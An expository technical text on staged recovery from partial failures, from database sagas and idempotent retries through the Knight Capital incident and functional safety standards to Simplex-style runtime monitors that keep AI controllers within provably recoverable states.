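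Three-phase commit, another remedy, adds a round of messages before the final decision. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) says it is often better to keep two phases and replicate each participating database across several computers. Some cloud databases keep their logs in shared storage. *Marlin* (2025) describes how this lets a working computer write to the log of an unresponsive one, so the transaction can finish without it.

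These designs cannot guarantee a decision in all circumstances. Gray and Lamport cite a theorem by Fischer, Lynch and Paterson that no deterministic protocol can guarantee one if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one computer may fail.

### Sagas: splitting a long task into steps

A lock that lasts a fraction of a second is tolerable, but one that lasts all afternoon is not. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, were concerned with long transactions that delay shorter ones by holding on to database resources. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, each of which commits and releases its locks straight away. Each step has a compensation, a new transaction that offsets the step's effect. The database guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensations amend the part that was done. If the steps are T1, T2 and so on, with compensations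 C1, C2 and so on, a saga that fails after its second step runs as follows:

T1, T2, C2, C1

Sagas are also useful when a task involves several organisations. Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga* notes that a lock shared across a network has high overhead and that some network failures make the lock impossible to obtain. An airline is also unlikely to let a travel website lock its seats while the website looks for a hotel.

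Suppose a website books a flight, then a hotel, and then finds that no rental car is available. In backward recovery, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the airline keeps a £30 fee, the customer has no trip and has lost £30. In forward recovery, the website keeps both bookings and tries again, perhaps with another rental company or a train ticket. Forward recovery requires a record of the completed steps and an alternative that can succeed.

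The order of the steps affects which kind of recovery is possible. If the flight is non-refundable, the website should book it last, after confirming the hotel and the car. If other steps have to follow an irreversible one, only forward recovery remains. Similarly, an aircraft landing automatically below the alert height continues with whatever equipment still works.

A program that stops halfway through a trip-booking saga leaves the customer with a partly booked trip. If the hotel allows free cancellation until Friday, that state is acceptable until then. The deadline works like a process safety time, because somebody has to finish or cancel the booking before it passes.

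Developers can use more than one method. *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (2025) describes a system that offers both sagas and two-phase commit. Developers have also begun to build similar transaction layers for AI agents. With two-phase commit, locks can cause a deadlock, where two transactions each wait for a lock that the other holds. The system then aborts one of them and reports that the program can retry it.

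### What compensation cannot do

Compensation offsets what happened but does not erase it. Accountants correct a wrong entry the same way, by adding another entry instead of rubbing out the first. In The Register's *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray recalled that accountants had told database researchers this at the start, and that decades of work on more ambitious schemes had largely confirmed it.

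Some effects cannot be offset. Gray's examples in an interview with Dr. Dobb's were drilling a hole in metal, firing a missile and handing somebody a dollar bill. The giver can ask for the dollar back, but the other person may refuse. A program can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient may already have read the first one. The best precaution is to delay such actions until the transaction has committed and can no longer be cancelled.

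Other people can also see and act on a saga's intermediate states. While the website held the last hotel room, another traveller may have booked a room across town, and cancelling the first booking does not bring that guest back to the hotel.

A compensation can itself fail. If a bank credits Ben before it debits Ann, and the debit fails, Ben may have spent the money before the bank can take it back. Taking Ann's £100 first is safer, since returning money to an account rarely fails. But her account may have closed, or the bank's computers may be down. The usual solution is to keep retrying the compensation and, if it still fails, ask a person to resolve it.

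### Why a retry needs idempotence

Retrying can also repeat a step that had already succeeded. Suppose the website sends a card company a request to charge £300 and gets no answer. The card company may never have received the request, or it may have charged the customer and its reply was lost. The website cannot tell which happened, much as Leeds could not tell whether London had committed. *Fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas* describes the same problem for a user who sees an error and tries again, which could double-book every part of a trip. If a service takes a million payments a day and loses one reply in 10,000, automatic retries without protection against duplicates would charge 100 customers twice a day.

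The remedy is to make the operation idempotent, so that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting Ann's balance to £400 is idempotent, unlike subtracting £100 from it. But setting the balance again is safe only if nothing else has changed it, because a late repeat would erase any deposit made in between.

Payment systems commonly have the sender attach the same unique identifier to every attempt at a charge. When the card company makes the charge, it stores the identifier and the result. If the identifier arrives again, the company returns the stored result without charging again. The company has to make the charge and store the identifier in one atomic transaction, because a crash between the two steps would leave a charge with no record.

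Gray applied the same idea to physical devices in 1981. The device should record that it has acted and ignore any command to repeat the action. But a drill, for example, cannot make a hole and record it in a single atomic transaction. If the power fails between the two steps, someone has to inspect the metal to find out whether the hole was drilled.

### Replacing software while it runs

Deploying a new version of a program can also leave partial work behind. Large services run on many computers, and engineers usually replace the software on a few at a time to keep the service running. Old and new versions then run side by side, sometimes for days, and each must be able to read what the other writes.

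Changes to the database are the hardest part. Suppose engineers want to replace a field containing a full name with separate fields for given and family names. If they delete the old field first, every computer still running the old code fails, and they can no longer solve a problem by going back to it. They can avoid this by making the change in stages:

1. Add the new fields and keep the old one.
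2. Install code that writes to both and still reads the old field.
3. Copy the existing names into the new fields.
4. Install code that reads the new fields but continues to write to both.
5. When no computer needs the old field, stop writing to it and then delete it.

These are staged safe states. The engineers can pause after any step, and they can also return to the previous version until the old field stops receiving new names. The drawback is that, for a period, the program does extra work and the two copies of a name may differ.

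In a staged rollout, engineers send a small share of the traffic to the new version and watch for errors before increasing that share. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests an hour and the new version gets 1% of them. A fault that affects one request in 1,000 has a 63% chance of appearing within an hour and a 95% chance within three hours. In those three hours it would affect about three requests, compared with 300 if the engineers had switched all the traffic at once. This works only if the new code does its real work during the rollout and somebody notices the errors.

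### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012, a partly completed software deployment caused huge losses within 45 minutes at the American stockbroker Knight Capital. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

From 27 July, Knight installed new code in stages on the eight servers of its order router, which splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues. The code was for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The programme did not start until 1 August, so the staged installation did not test the code on the orders it was meant to handle.

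A technician forgot to copy the new code to the eighth server. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the deployment, and nobody noticed. That server still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a yes-or-no flag on each order that had once activated it. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, which left nothing to stop the function once an order was filled.

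The first signs came at about 8:01 that morning, when an internal system began sending emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly while the eighth kept sending orders. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers also still had Power Peg, and incoming orders now activated it there.

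The previous version was no longer a safe state, because the orders had changed as well as the code. It had been harmless for years because no orders carried the flag, but now they did. Returning to the previous version is a common response to a bad deployment, but here the team would also have had to block the flagged orders or disconnect the router.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The account holding these positions had a $2 million limit, which they would have passed within a second at the average rate, but no automatic control connected the limit to trading. The main risk monitor relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

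The SEC (2013) said that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and that staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. It announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first case under its market access rule.

Two-phase commit assumes that a faulty computer stops, but Knight's servers kept running. Each unwanted trade was complete, so there was no unfinished work to undo from a log. Disconnecting the router earlier would have prevented further trades but left Knight holding its existing positions while their prices kept moving. Knight had to offset those positions with compensating trades, which left it with a loss of more than $460 million.

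## Writing the requirement into functional safety standards, since 1998

Knight's staff had no clear instructions on when to disconnect the order router or what to do next. For dangerous machines and plants, functional safety standards require engineers to settle such questions in writing before they build the system. Until the 1980s, most automatic shutdown systems used electromechanical relays, which engineers found easy to understand and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until an unusual condition triggered it. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes how companies worked through the IEC on rules for using such controllers safely, which resulted in IEC 61508 in 1998.

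IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. Manufacturers use it to certify products, and committees have derived standards for particular sectors from it, such as IEC 61511. Plant owners and engineering companies use IEC 61511 to combine certified products into a working system.

### What goes into a specification

Engineers first analyse the hazards of a process and decide how much each safety function must reduce the risk, then write a safety requirements specification. Clause 10.3 of IEC 61511-1 lists the specification's contents. The list has had 29 entries since 2016, including the safe state, the events that trigger the function and how often they happen, the measurements and their limits, the response time, the required reliability, the interval between tests, and the rules for resetting the system.

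This list suits a stop valve, which only has to stay closed once it has closed, but it is less complete for a cooling pump. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, one entry covers the time for bringing the process to a safe state, but none covers how long the system must keep it there. The closest is an entry on functions that must survive a major accident, which gives the example of how long a valve must keep working in a fire. There are no separate entries for the order of the intermediate states, the stored water and fuel, or the condition for switching the function off. The 2016 list, as Lundteigen reproduces it, has the same gaps. Engineers can add these points themselves, and they need to do so for a process with no passive safe state.

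### A sample specification for emergency cooling

This example uses the five-tonne batch from the section on chemical reactors, which reacts at 80°C and could heat itself to 125°C if cooling fails. If emergency cooling starts within six minutes, the batch will be no hotter than 127°C and give off about 60 kW of heat. The system specified here can remove 100 kW at that temperature. All the figures are illustrative.

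| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The reactor bursts after losing normal cooling |
| Demand | Loss of cooling water or mains power, about once in ten years |
| Trigger | Two of three sensors show low coolant flow for 10 seconds, or a batch temperature above 88°C |
| Response time | Full emergency flow within six minutes of the loss |
| Successful operation | 8.6 tonnes of water an hour through the jacket, with the stirrer turning |
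| Reliability | SIL 2, with at most one failure in 200 demands, counting both the start and a 12-hour run |
| Stored supplies | 110 tonnes of water at 15°C; 140 kWh for the stirrer and electric pump; 12 hours of fuel for the diesel pump |
| Loss of power or compressed air | Springs open the water valves and close the feed valve |
| Failure of one pump | The other takes over; staff start no new batch until both work |
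| Tests | Start each pump monthly; run each for 12 hours at full flow once a year |
| Reset | Impossible until the batch meets the end condition |
| Surroundings | Pumps in separate rooms, cables on separate routes, pipes safe from frost |

The system acts in this order:

1. Close the feed valve.
2. Switch the stirrer to the emergency supply.
3. Open the water valves and start the electric pump.
4. If the flow is still too low after 30 seconds, start the diesel pump.
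5. If the batch passes 130°C or the stirrer stops, use stored nitrogen pressure to inject 2.5 tonnes of cold water into the batch.

The batch then passes through these states:

| State | Time limit | What keeps it safe | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed closed, no cooling yet | 6 minutes | The time left before a runaway | Full flow in the jacket |
| Cooling to 80°C | 3 hours | One pump, water, stirrer | The batch reaches 80°C |
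| Cooling to 30°C | 12 hours from the trigger | One pump, water, stirrer | Below 30°C and steady for an hour with the pump off; a sample shows that the reaction is complete |
| Cold batch | About 7 months, even if no heat escaped | Nothing | Staff empty the reactor |
| Fallback: batch diluted with cold water, at about 80°C | 12 hours | Low temperature | Staff restore cooling |

The 12-hour limit is based on the cooling rate and includes a margin, since the batch takes about seven and a half hours to cool to 30°C with the jacket water averaging 20°C. At full load, each kilogram of water warms by 10°C and absorbs 42 kJ, so removing 100 kW requires 2.4 kilograms a second, or 103 tonnes in 12 hours. The system can't stop at the normal working temperature, because a batch left at 80°C with no way to lose heat would explode in a little over a day.

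IEC 61511 already requires a safety system to hold the safe state until someone resets it, unless the specification provides otherwise. Tying the reset to the end condition prevents staff from releasing the system too early, as they did at Iwakuni-Ohtake. If the trigger was a false alarm, the company may lose a batch. The fallback is included because both pumps depend on one stirrer.

Two safe states can also conflict, as with the vessels that share one flare. If a second reactor shared the water store, a power failure that started both systems would empty the store in under six and a half hours, before either batch was cold. Ed Marszal, president of the process safety consultancy Kenexis, says he has seen only a handful of cases in which one safety function created a new hazard. He recommends a checklist question about such combinations, because hazard reviews usually consider one deviation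 at a time.

### Two ways to measure reliability

The standards grade a safety function in one of two ways, depending on whether it acts on demand or works continuously.

| Level | Demand mode: average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10^-5 to 10^-4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |
| SIL 3 | 10^-4 to 10^-3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
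| SIL 2 | 10^-3 to 10^-2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 1 | 10^-2 to 10^-1 | 10 to 100 times | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |

The same device can earn different grades in the two columns. Suppose it fails dangerously at a rate λ of 10^-6 per hour, and nobody notices until the next test. If it acts only on demand and staff test it every τ hours, it is out of order for half an interval, on average, after each failure:

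average probability of failure on demand ≈ λτ/2

In demand mode, the device has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.0044 if staff test it yearly, which is SIL 2, and 0.00037 if they test it monthly, which is SIL 3. In continuous mode, the same device is SIL 1 however often staff test it, because its failure starts the hazard at once. If an emergency occurs every ten years, the demand-mode device with a yearly test leads to an accident about once in 2,300 years. The continuous-mode device leads to one about every 114 years.

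Under the 2003 text, engineers normally use the continuous column once demands come more than once a year. It also tells them to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, since few plants can maintain that performance for decades. Railway signalling, however, relies on SIL 4 functions, according to Lundteigen.

For emergency cooling, the designer adds the probability that it fails to start to the probability that it fails during the run.

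### Why finding a fault may not help

A detected fault in an ordinary safety function is a minor problem because the system can trip the process, but with a cooling function, tripping may cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

Consider a controller that fails once in 100,000 hours on average. In half of these failures, its outputs switch off by themselves. In another 45%, its self-tests find a fault and switch the outputs off. The other 5% go unnoticed. If the outputs hold a fuel valve open, only the unnoticed failures are dangerous. They occur at 5 × 10^-7 per hour, within the SIL 2 range. If the outputs run the only cooling pump, all the failures can stop the cooling, and the dangerous failure rate is 10^-5 per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1.

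Product certificates often give a safe failure fraction, the share of failures that are safe or detected. For this controller it is 95%, but this is useful only to a buyer whose process is safe with the outputs off. Lundteigen notes that engineers may count detected dangerous failures only if the system then goes to the safe state or someone resolves them in time.

Detection helps the cooling function if a second controller can take over. If the changeover works 99 times in 100, failures that switch the outputs off interrupt the cooling at a rate of only about 10^-7 per hour. Unnoticed failures add 5 × 10^-7 per hour because they never trigger the changeover. The total is in the SIL 2 range, and better self-tests would reduce it more than a better changeover switch.

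The requirements in clause 11.3 of IEC 61511 also depend on whether the system has a spare. If a system can tolerate one fault, operators may keep the process running while they repair it, as long as they finish within the repair time assumed in the reliability calculation. For a continuous mode function with no spare, the clause allows only an action that achieves or maintains a safe state. The owner of a peroxide warehouse with one refrigeration unit has no such action, so in practice the clause calls for a second unit or some other emergency measure.

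Sometimes the process can move to a less demanding state. Kenexis gives the example of a Claus reactor, which turns hydrogen sulphide from an oil refinery into sulphur. Some refineries add pure oxygen to the reactor's air supply to increase output, but too much oxygen can set the catalyst on fire. If the temperature sensor that guards against this fails, tripping the reactor may stop the whole refinery. The operators can instead shut off the pure oxygen and run on air alone, at lower output, while they replace the sensor. Marszal says most companies assume 72 hours for any repair, which may be too short on an offshore platform or in northern Alaska.

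### Actuators that need energy to act

Cutting power is the standard way to make a machine safe. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), a paper by the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, rules this out where losing energy creates a hazard, such as a clamp releasing a tool.

Few functions need energy in every part. In the sample specification, springs set the valves to the right position, so the pump and the stirrer use most of the energy. To check the wiring of a circuit that acts when energised, engineers can fit an end-of-line monitor, which continuously passes a current too weak to operate the actuator. If a wire breaks, the current stops and an alarm sounds. The monitor does not check whether the motor will turn or the battery will last, so the sample also requires full-length test runs.

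Stored energy can also leak away. A 100-litre air tank whose pressure can drop from 7 to 4 bar supplies about 300 litres of air at atmospheric pressure, enough for seven strokes of a valve that uses 40 litres per stroke. A leak of two litres a minute would use up this air in two and a half hours, so a valve that has to stay open for 12 hours needs a larger tank, a tighter system or a spring.

The 2003 edition required more redundancy for actuators that do not fail safe. The actuators in a SIL 2 function normally had to tolerate one fault, or two if they neither failed mostly towards the safe state nor revealed their faults. A standby pump whose faults stay hidden would therefore have needed two spares instead of one, though the rules allowed one fewer for suitable equipment with a good record in similar service. The 2016 edition replaced this with a simpler table, which requires a SIL 2 function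 to tolerate one fault only if it works continuously or faces frequent demands.

### The arithmetic of two pumps

Suppose two pumps run continuously and either can cool the process alone. Each fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and a repair takes 24 hours. Cooling stops if one pump fails and the other fails before the repair is complete. If the failures are independent, the rate is:

2 × 10^-5 × (10^-5 × 24) = 4.8 × 10^-9 per hour

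The factor of 2 is there because either pump can fail first. On this calculation the pair reaches SIL 4. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both, such as dirty water or a maintenance error, these add:

0.05 × 10^-5 = 5 × 10^-7 per hour

That is a hundred times the independent rate, and it puts the pair in SIL 2. The table shows what different improvements achieve.

| Design | Independent failures per hour | Common-cause failures per hour | Level |
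|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pumps | 4.8 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-7 | SIL 2 |
| Same, with 12-hour repair | 2.4 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-7 | SIL 2 |
| Three identical pumps | 1.7 × 10^-12 | 5 × 10^-7 | SIL 2 |
| Two different pumps, 1% common share | 4.8 × 10^-9 | 1 × 10^-7 | SIL 2, narrowly |
| Two different pumps, 0.5% common share | 4.8 × 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-8 | SIL 3 |

Faster repairs or a third pump with the same weaknesses would achieve almost nothing. Diversity helps only if it is thorough, because an electric pump and a diesel pump that draw from the same intake will both fail if it is blocked. The share of failures with a common cause is also the least certain number in the calculation. Such failures are too rare for most plants to measure, so engineers usually estimate the share from a checklist, like the one in Part 6 of IEC 61508, that covers separation, diversity and similar features.

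A time limit makes a larger difference. Suppose the two original pumps are on standby for an emergency that happens once in ten years, and then have to run for 12 hours. The chance that a shared cause stops both during the run is 12 × 5 × 10^-7, or 6 in a million. The main risk is now that they fail to start. If each pump fails to start once in 100 attempts, and 5% of these failures again have a shared cause, both fail to start about 6 times in 10,000. Pump failures would then cause an accident about once in 17,000 years, compared with about once in 230 years if the pumps were the only cooling and had to run all the time. Much of the gain comes from having normal cooling as well, but this arrangement is possible because the process eventually becomes safe by itself. Sensors, valves, the controller and the stirrer can use up the rest of the one-in-200 allowance in the specification.

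### Staging in three sectors

Machine builders, factory owners and carmakers have each found a way to describe a process that needs time to become safe.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the control system cuts power to the motors at once and the machine coasts to rest. In category 1, it uses power to brake the machine, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. In category 2, it stops the machine and leaves the power on. A heavy grinding wheel might spin for a minute after a category 0 stop but only a few seconds under powered braking, so category 1 is safer. A motor that holds up a heavy load may need category 2, unless a mechanical brake can hold the load. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so the designer of such a machine must provide a way to hold the load without power.

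The 2019 ZVEI paper deals with faults in the safety system itself, for machines with two channels that can each perform the safety function. Traditionally, these machines stop at once if one channel fails. The paper proposes three kinds of degraded operation instead. The machine can run on the remaining channel for a limited time, up to about a week. It can run without a time limit if people add precautions such as barriers or protective equipment, or if another safety function reduces the danger, for example by allowing only slow movement. No standard described this kind of operation when the paper appeared.

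Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, if a car can't reach a safe state before a fault could cause harm, its remaining equipment has to keep it safe in the meantime. The standard calls this emergency operation. For example, a car that loses part of its steering assistance on a motorway can't become safe by switching off the rest. The 2018 edition defines an emergency operation tolerance time interval, which is how long the car can stay in this condition without unreasonable risk. The maker has to show that the car can reach a safe state within that time.

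| Approach | What continues | Time limit | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop category 1 | Powered braking | Usually seconds | Power off |
| ZVEI, time-limited operation | Production, with one safety channel | Up to about a week | Repair or stop |
| ISO 26262 emergency operation | Driving, on remaining or reduced functions | The interval the maker has justified | A safe state, such as standing off the road |

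### Does degraded operation excuse running with faults?

Critics can object that these rules let owners run faulty equipment. An owner with a week to repair a channel may take the whole week and then ask for more time. ZVEI replies that immediate stops reduce safety too, because workers who lose production to them are tempted to defeat the safety devices. That is plausible, though the paper gives no figures for how often workers do this.

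The paper also sets conditions for degraded operation. The machine's manufacturer or integrator must design it in advance, for defined faults. The part that decides whether to continue must be at least as reliable as the safety function. The machine must signal its condition to the staff, and stop when the time allowance runs out or a second fault occurs. Nobody may use the allowance again before a repair.

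Suppose a two-channel function averages 5 × 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour, within SIL 3, and either channel alone averages 10^-6. Running on a single channel for one week a year raises the yearly average to about 7 × 10^-8, still below the SIL 3 limit of 10^-7. Three such weeks would raise it above the limit. The yearly average does not show that anyone working at the machine during those weeks faces about twenty times the usual failure rate.

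The condition that only random faults qualify is harder to meet. The system has to stop at once if the fault comes from a design error or a cause that affects both channels, but the first symptom may look the same as that of a random fault. In the two-pump example, the chance that an independent fault stops the second pump within 24 hours is about one in 4,200. If shared causes strike the pumps some hours apart, the second pump will fail after about one in 40 first failures. ZVEI therefore says that designers should not extend the time limit as far as random failure rates alone would allow.

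Stopping a reactor's cooling because one pump has failed would only make things worse while the chemicals are reacting, so the objection is weak during a batch. It applies fully to the next batch, which is why the sample specification forbids starting one. Of ZVEI's three options, unlimited operation with human precautions is the weakest, since the examples include warning tape. Slow movement is better because it reduces the danger itself.

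### Artificial intelligence in the standards

The 2003 edition of IEC 61511 let engineers use certain general-purpose controllers for SIL 2 functions based on their record, provided that the system "does not use artificial intelligence nor dynamic reconfiguration". Dynamic reconfiguration means that a system rearranges itself while running, such as to work around a fault. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, still current in December 2026, lists both techniques as not recommended for SIL 2 and above. Lundteigen reads it as not permitting AI at all. One reason is that a trained system's specification is implicit in its training data, and engineers cannot review its code line by line.

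The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment protected by a conventional safety function, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The second use is the easiest to justify if the safety function can simply cut the power. If the process needs continuous control, the safety function has to include a conventional controller that can take over from the AI and keep the process safe.

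ISO and IEC are turning this report into a technical specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice, describes Part 1 as requirements for the same three uses. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain examples. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*.

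The third edition of IEC 61508 will depend on that work. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety methods can handle class I, class II needs additional methods, and nobody knows adequate methods for class III. The draft of Part 1, in BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, covers class I, and class II if engineers also follow TS 22440. For class III, only the hardware that runs the software can have a safety integrity level. IEC's record for Part 2 shows that the final text reached the approval stage on 29 May 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

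In September 2026, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* reported that experts from China and the United States would lead work on an international standard for AI safety in cars, which will cover diagnosis and redundancy. Li Bo, a researcher at China's automotive standards institute, said that automated driving should fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours, and that engineers will divide this allowance among the AI subsystems. This rate, 10^-4 failures per hour, is ten times the highest rate of dangerous failures that SIL 1 allows, though not every driving failure would be dangerous.

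## Proving that a way to safety always exists, since about 2000

Under the draft of the next IEC 61508, AI software that nobody knows how to verify cannot have a safety integrity level. Engineers who want to use such software can put a check between it and the process. The check allows an action only if a simpler, verified fallback could still bring the process to a safe state after it. Since about 2000, control engineers have worked out the conditions under which this check guarantees that the process will stay safe, whatever the AI outputs.

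### Safe sets with and without control

The proof describes the process at each moment by a few numbers, which engineers call its state. For a car these might be its position and speed, and for a chemical batch its temperature and the amount of each ingredient. A model f predicts the next state from the present state x and the action u:

next state = f(x, u)

Let K be the set of acceptable states, for example all those in which the car is not touching an obstacle. K describes only the present, so a car driving towards a wall at 100 km/h is in K until it hits the wall. Two further definitions cover what can happen later:

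- A set P inside K is *invariant* without control if the process stays in P when the controller does nothing. In symbols, f(x, 0) is in P for every x in P. These are passive safe states, such as those of a car parked on level ground.
- A set V inside K is *control-invariant*, or viable, if some available action always keeps the process in V. In symbols, for every x in V there is an available u for which f(x, u) is in V. These include actively held safe states, such as those of a peroxide store with working refrigeration.

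Being in V means only that a suitable action exists. Something still has to find that action and carry it out at every step.

### The viability kernel

In the 1970s the French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to develop viability theory, which studies how systems can stay within limits. Its central idea is the viability kernel, the largest viable set inside K:

Viab(K) = all states in K from which some sequence of actions keeps the process in K forever

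A state can be acceptable and still lie outside the kernel. Suppose a vessel bursts at 200°C, and once the batch passes 130°C, even the strongest cooling cannot stop it from heating itself further. At 150°C the vessel is still intact, but no action can prevent it from bursting. In the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the states from which failure is unavoidable the inevitable failure set.

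A computer can find the kernel by elimination. It starts with the set K and removes every state from which all actions lead outside the set. It repeats this on the remaining set until there are no more states to remove. If no states are left, the process cannot stay within its limits from any starting state.

This takes too long for most real machines. With 100 values for each number in the state, two numbers give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion. Zheng and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about five numbers, unless engineers can split the problem into parts. Wind, friction and other people also affect the next state. A cautious designer therefore keeps only the states from which the controller can cope with every disturbance in the model, which makes the kernel smaller.

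### The always-recoverable rule

Engineers can avoid calculating the whole kernel by choosing one fallback and one lasting safe set T that it can reach. Let R be the set of states from which this fallback reaches T without leaving K on the way. The operating rule is then:

take action u in state x only if f(x, u) is in R for every disturbance in the model

The proof is by induction. The process starts in R. If an action passes the check, the next state is also in R. If it fails the check, the fallback takes over while the process is still in R and brings it to T. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the process can always be brought to T.

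*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a British research programme, describes a version in which the backup need only be very likely to succeed. In this version, if the system has not certified an action in time, it switches to the backup it certified one step earlier, so a slow or crashed checker has the same effect as one that rejects the action.

The rule requires that a fallback remain available as well as that the next state be acceptable. When the last shift at Seveso went home, the batch was still in an acceptable state, but its fallback, the quench, was no longer available.

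However, R is usually smaller than the viability kernel. For example, if the fallback can only brake, the rule forbids speeds at which a car could still avoid an obstacle by swerving. A better fallback therefore restricts the main controller less.

### A car that sees 60 metres ahead

Suppose an automated car can see 60 metres of clear road, needs 0.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 6 m/s². Its fallback is to brake in a straight line, and T is the set of states in which it stands still. At speed v it travels 0.5v metres before the brakes act and v²/12 metres while they slow it down. It can stop within the road it sees if:

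0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 60

The highest speed that satisfies this is 24 m/s, or 86 km/h. At that speed the car travels 12 metres while reacting and 48 metres while braking.

At 25 m/s the car needs 64.6 metres to stop. If a fallen tree lies just beyond the 60 metres, the car will hit it at 7.4 m/s (27 km/h) even if it brakes the moment the tree comes into view. At 30 m/s it would hit the tree at 19 m/s (68 km/h). No later decision can restore the guarantee for that stretch of road. The driver or computer can still slow down, but the car will avoid a crash only if no tree is there, which is usually the case.

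| Conditions | Highest speed with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| As above | 24.0 m/s (86 km/h) |
| Reaction time of 1 second | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Only 30 metres of road in view | 16.2 m/s (58 km/h) |

The car must be within the lower speed limit when the conditions begin. For example, it must slow to 16.2 m/s before it reaches a bend that cuts its view to 30 metres.

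### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple backup

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A University of Illinois lecture based on Sha's slides, *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well but is less reliable, a simple controller that performs less well but is highly reliable, and a safety check that switches between them. According to Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation Sha supervised, the system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

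Sha's introductory example was sorting a list. A program can use a fast, complicated method and check whether the result is in order. If it is not, the program sorts again with a slow method that has been proved correct. This works because a wrong list does no harm before the check. A wrong command to a moving machine may do damage before anyone can judge the result, so the monitor in a control system has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover.

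Zheng and colleagues write the switching condition with a safety value V(x), which is positive inside the region where the backup works and zero at its edge:

- if V(x) ≥ δ, the main controller acts
- otherwise, the backup acts

For the car, V can be the length of clear road minus the stopping distance. The margin δ covers how much V can fall before the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second and the main controller can accelerate at 2 m/s², a car at 24 m/s can travel 2.4 metres between checks while its stopping distance grows by 0.9 metres. A margin of 3.4 metres is enough, and it lowers the top speed to about 23.2 m/s.

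Sha also argued that developers should spend their effort on a simple backup instead of several complex versions that vote. In Sha's model, a program's failure rate rises with its complexity C and falls with the development effort E, so its chance of completing a mission is e^(−C/E). If C is 1 and E is 10, a single program succeeds 90% of the time. If three teams each get a third of the effort, each team's version succeeds 74% of the time, and a majority vote succeeds 83% of the time even if the versions fail independently. If the developers instead divide the effort equally between the complex program and a backup one-tenth as complex, the two succeed 82% and 98% of the time, and at least one works in 99.6% of missions.

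The last figure assumes that failures are independent and that the monitor catches every error in time. Knight and Leveson's experiment gives reason to doubt that failures are independent, though a much simpler program using a different method should share fewer errors with the program it monitors than three versions of the same program share with each other.

A backup may be too complicated to verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes an architecture that replaces the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. The paper proves that the architecture is safe without using information about the internals of either the main or the backup controller. In one of its case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the controllers occasionally gave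 unsafe commands. The safety proof depends instead on the checker and its model of the aircraft.

### Storing the way out before it is needed

A predictive safety filter plans a new fallback at every step. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger described one in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018). It works as follows:

1. A learning controller proposes an action.
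2. The filter looks for a plan of N steps that stays within the limits and ends in a terminal safe set. The first action of the plan should be as close as possible to the proposal.
3. If the filter finds a plan, the machine carries out the first action and stores the rest.
4. If it finds none, the machine carries out the next action of the stored plan, which is now one step shorter.
5. In the terminal set, a simple controller already known to be safe there takes over.

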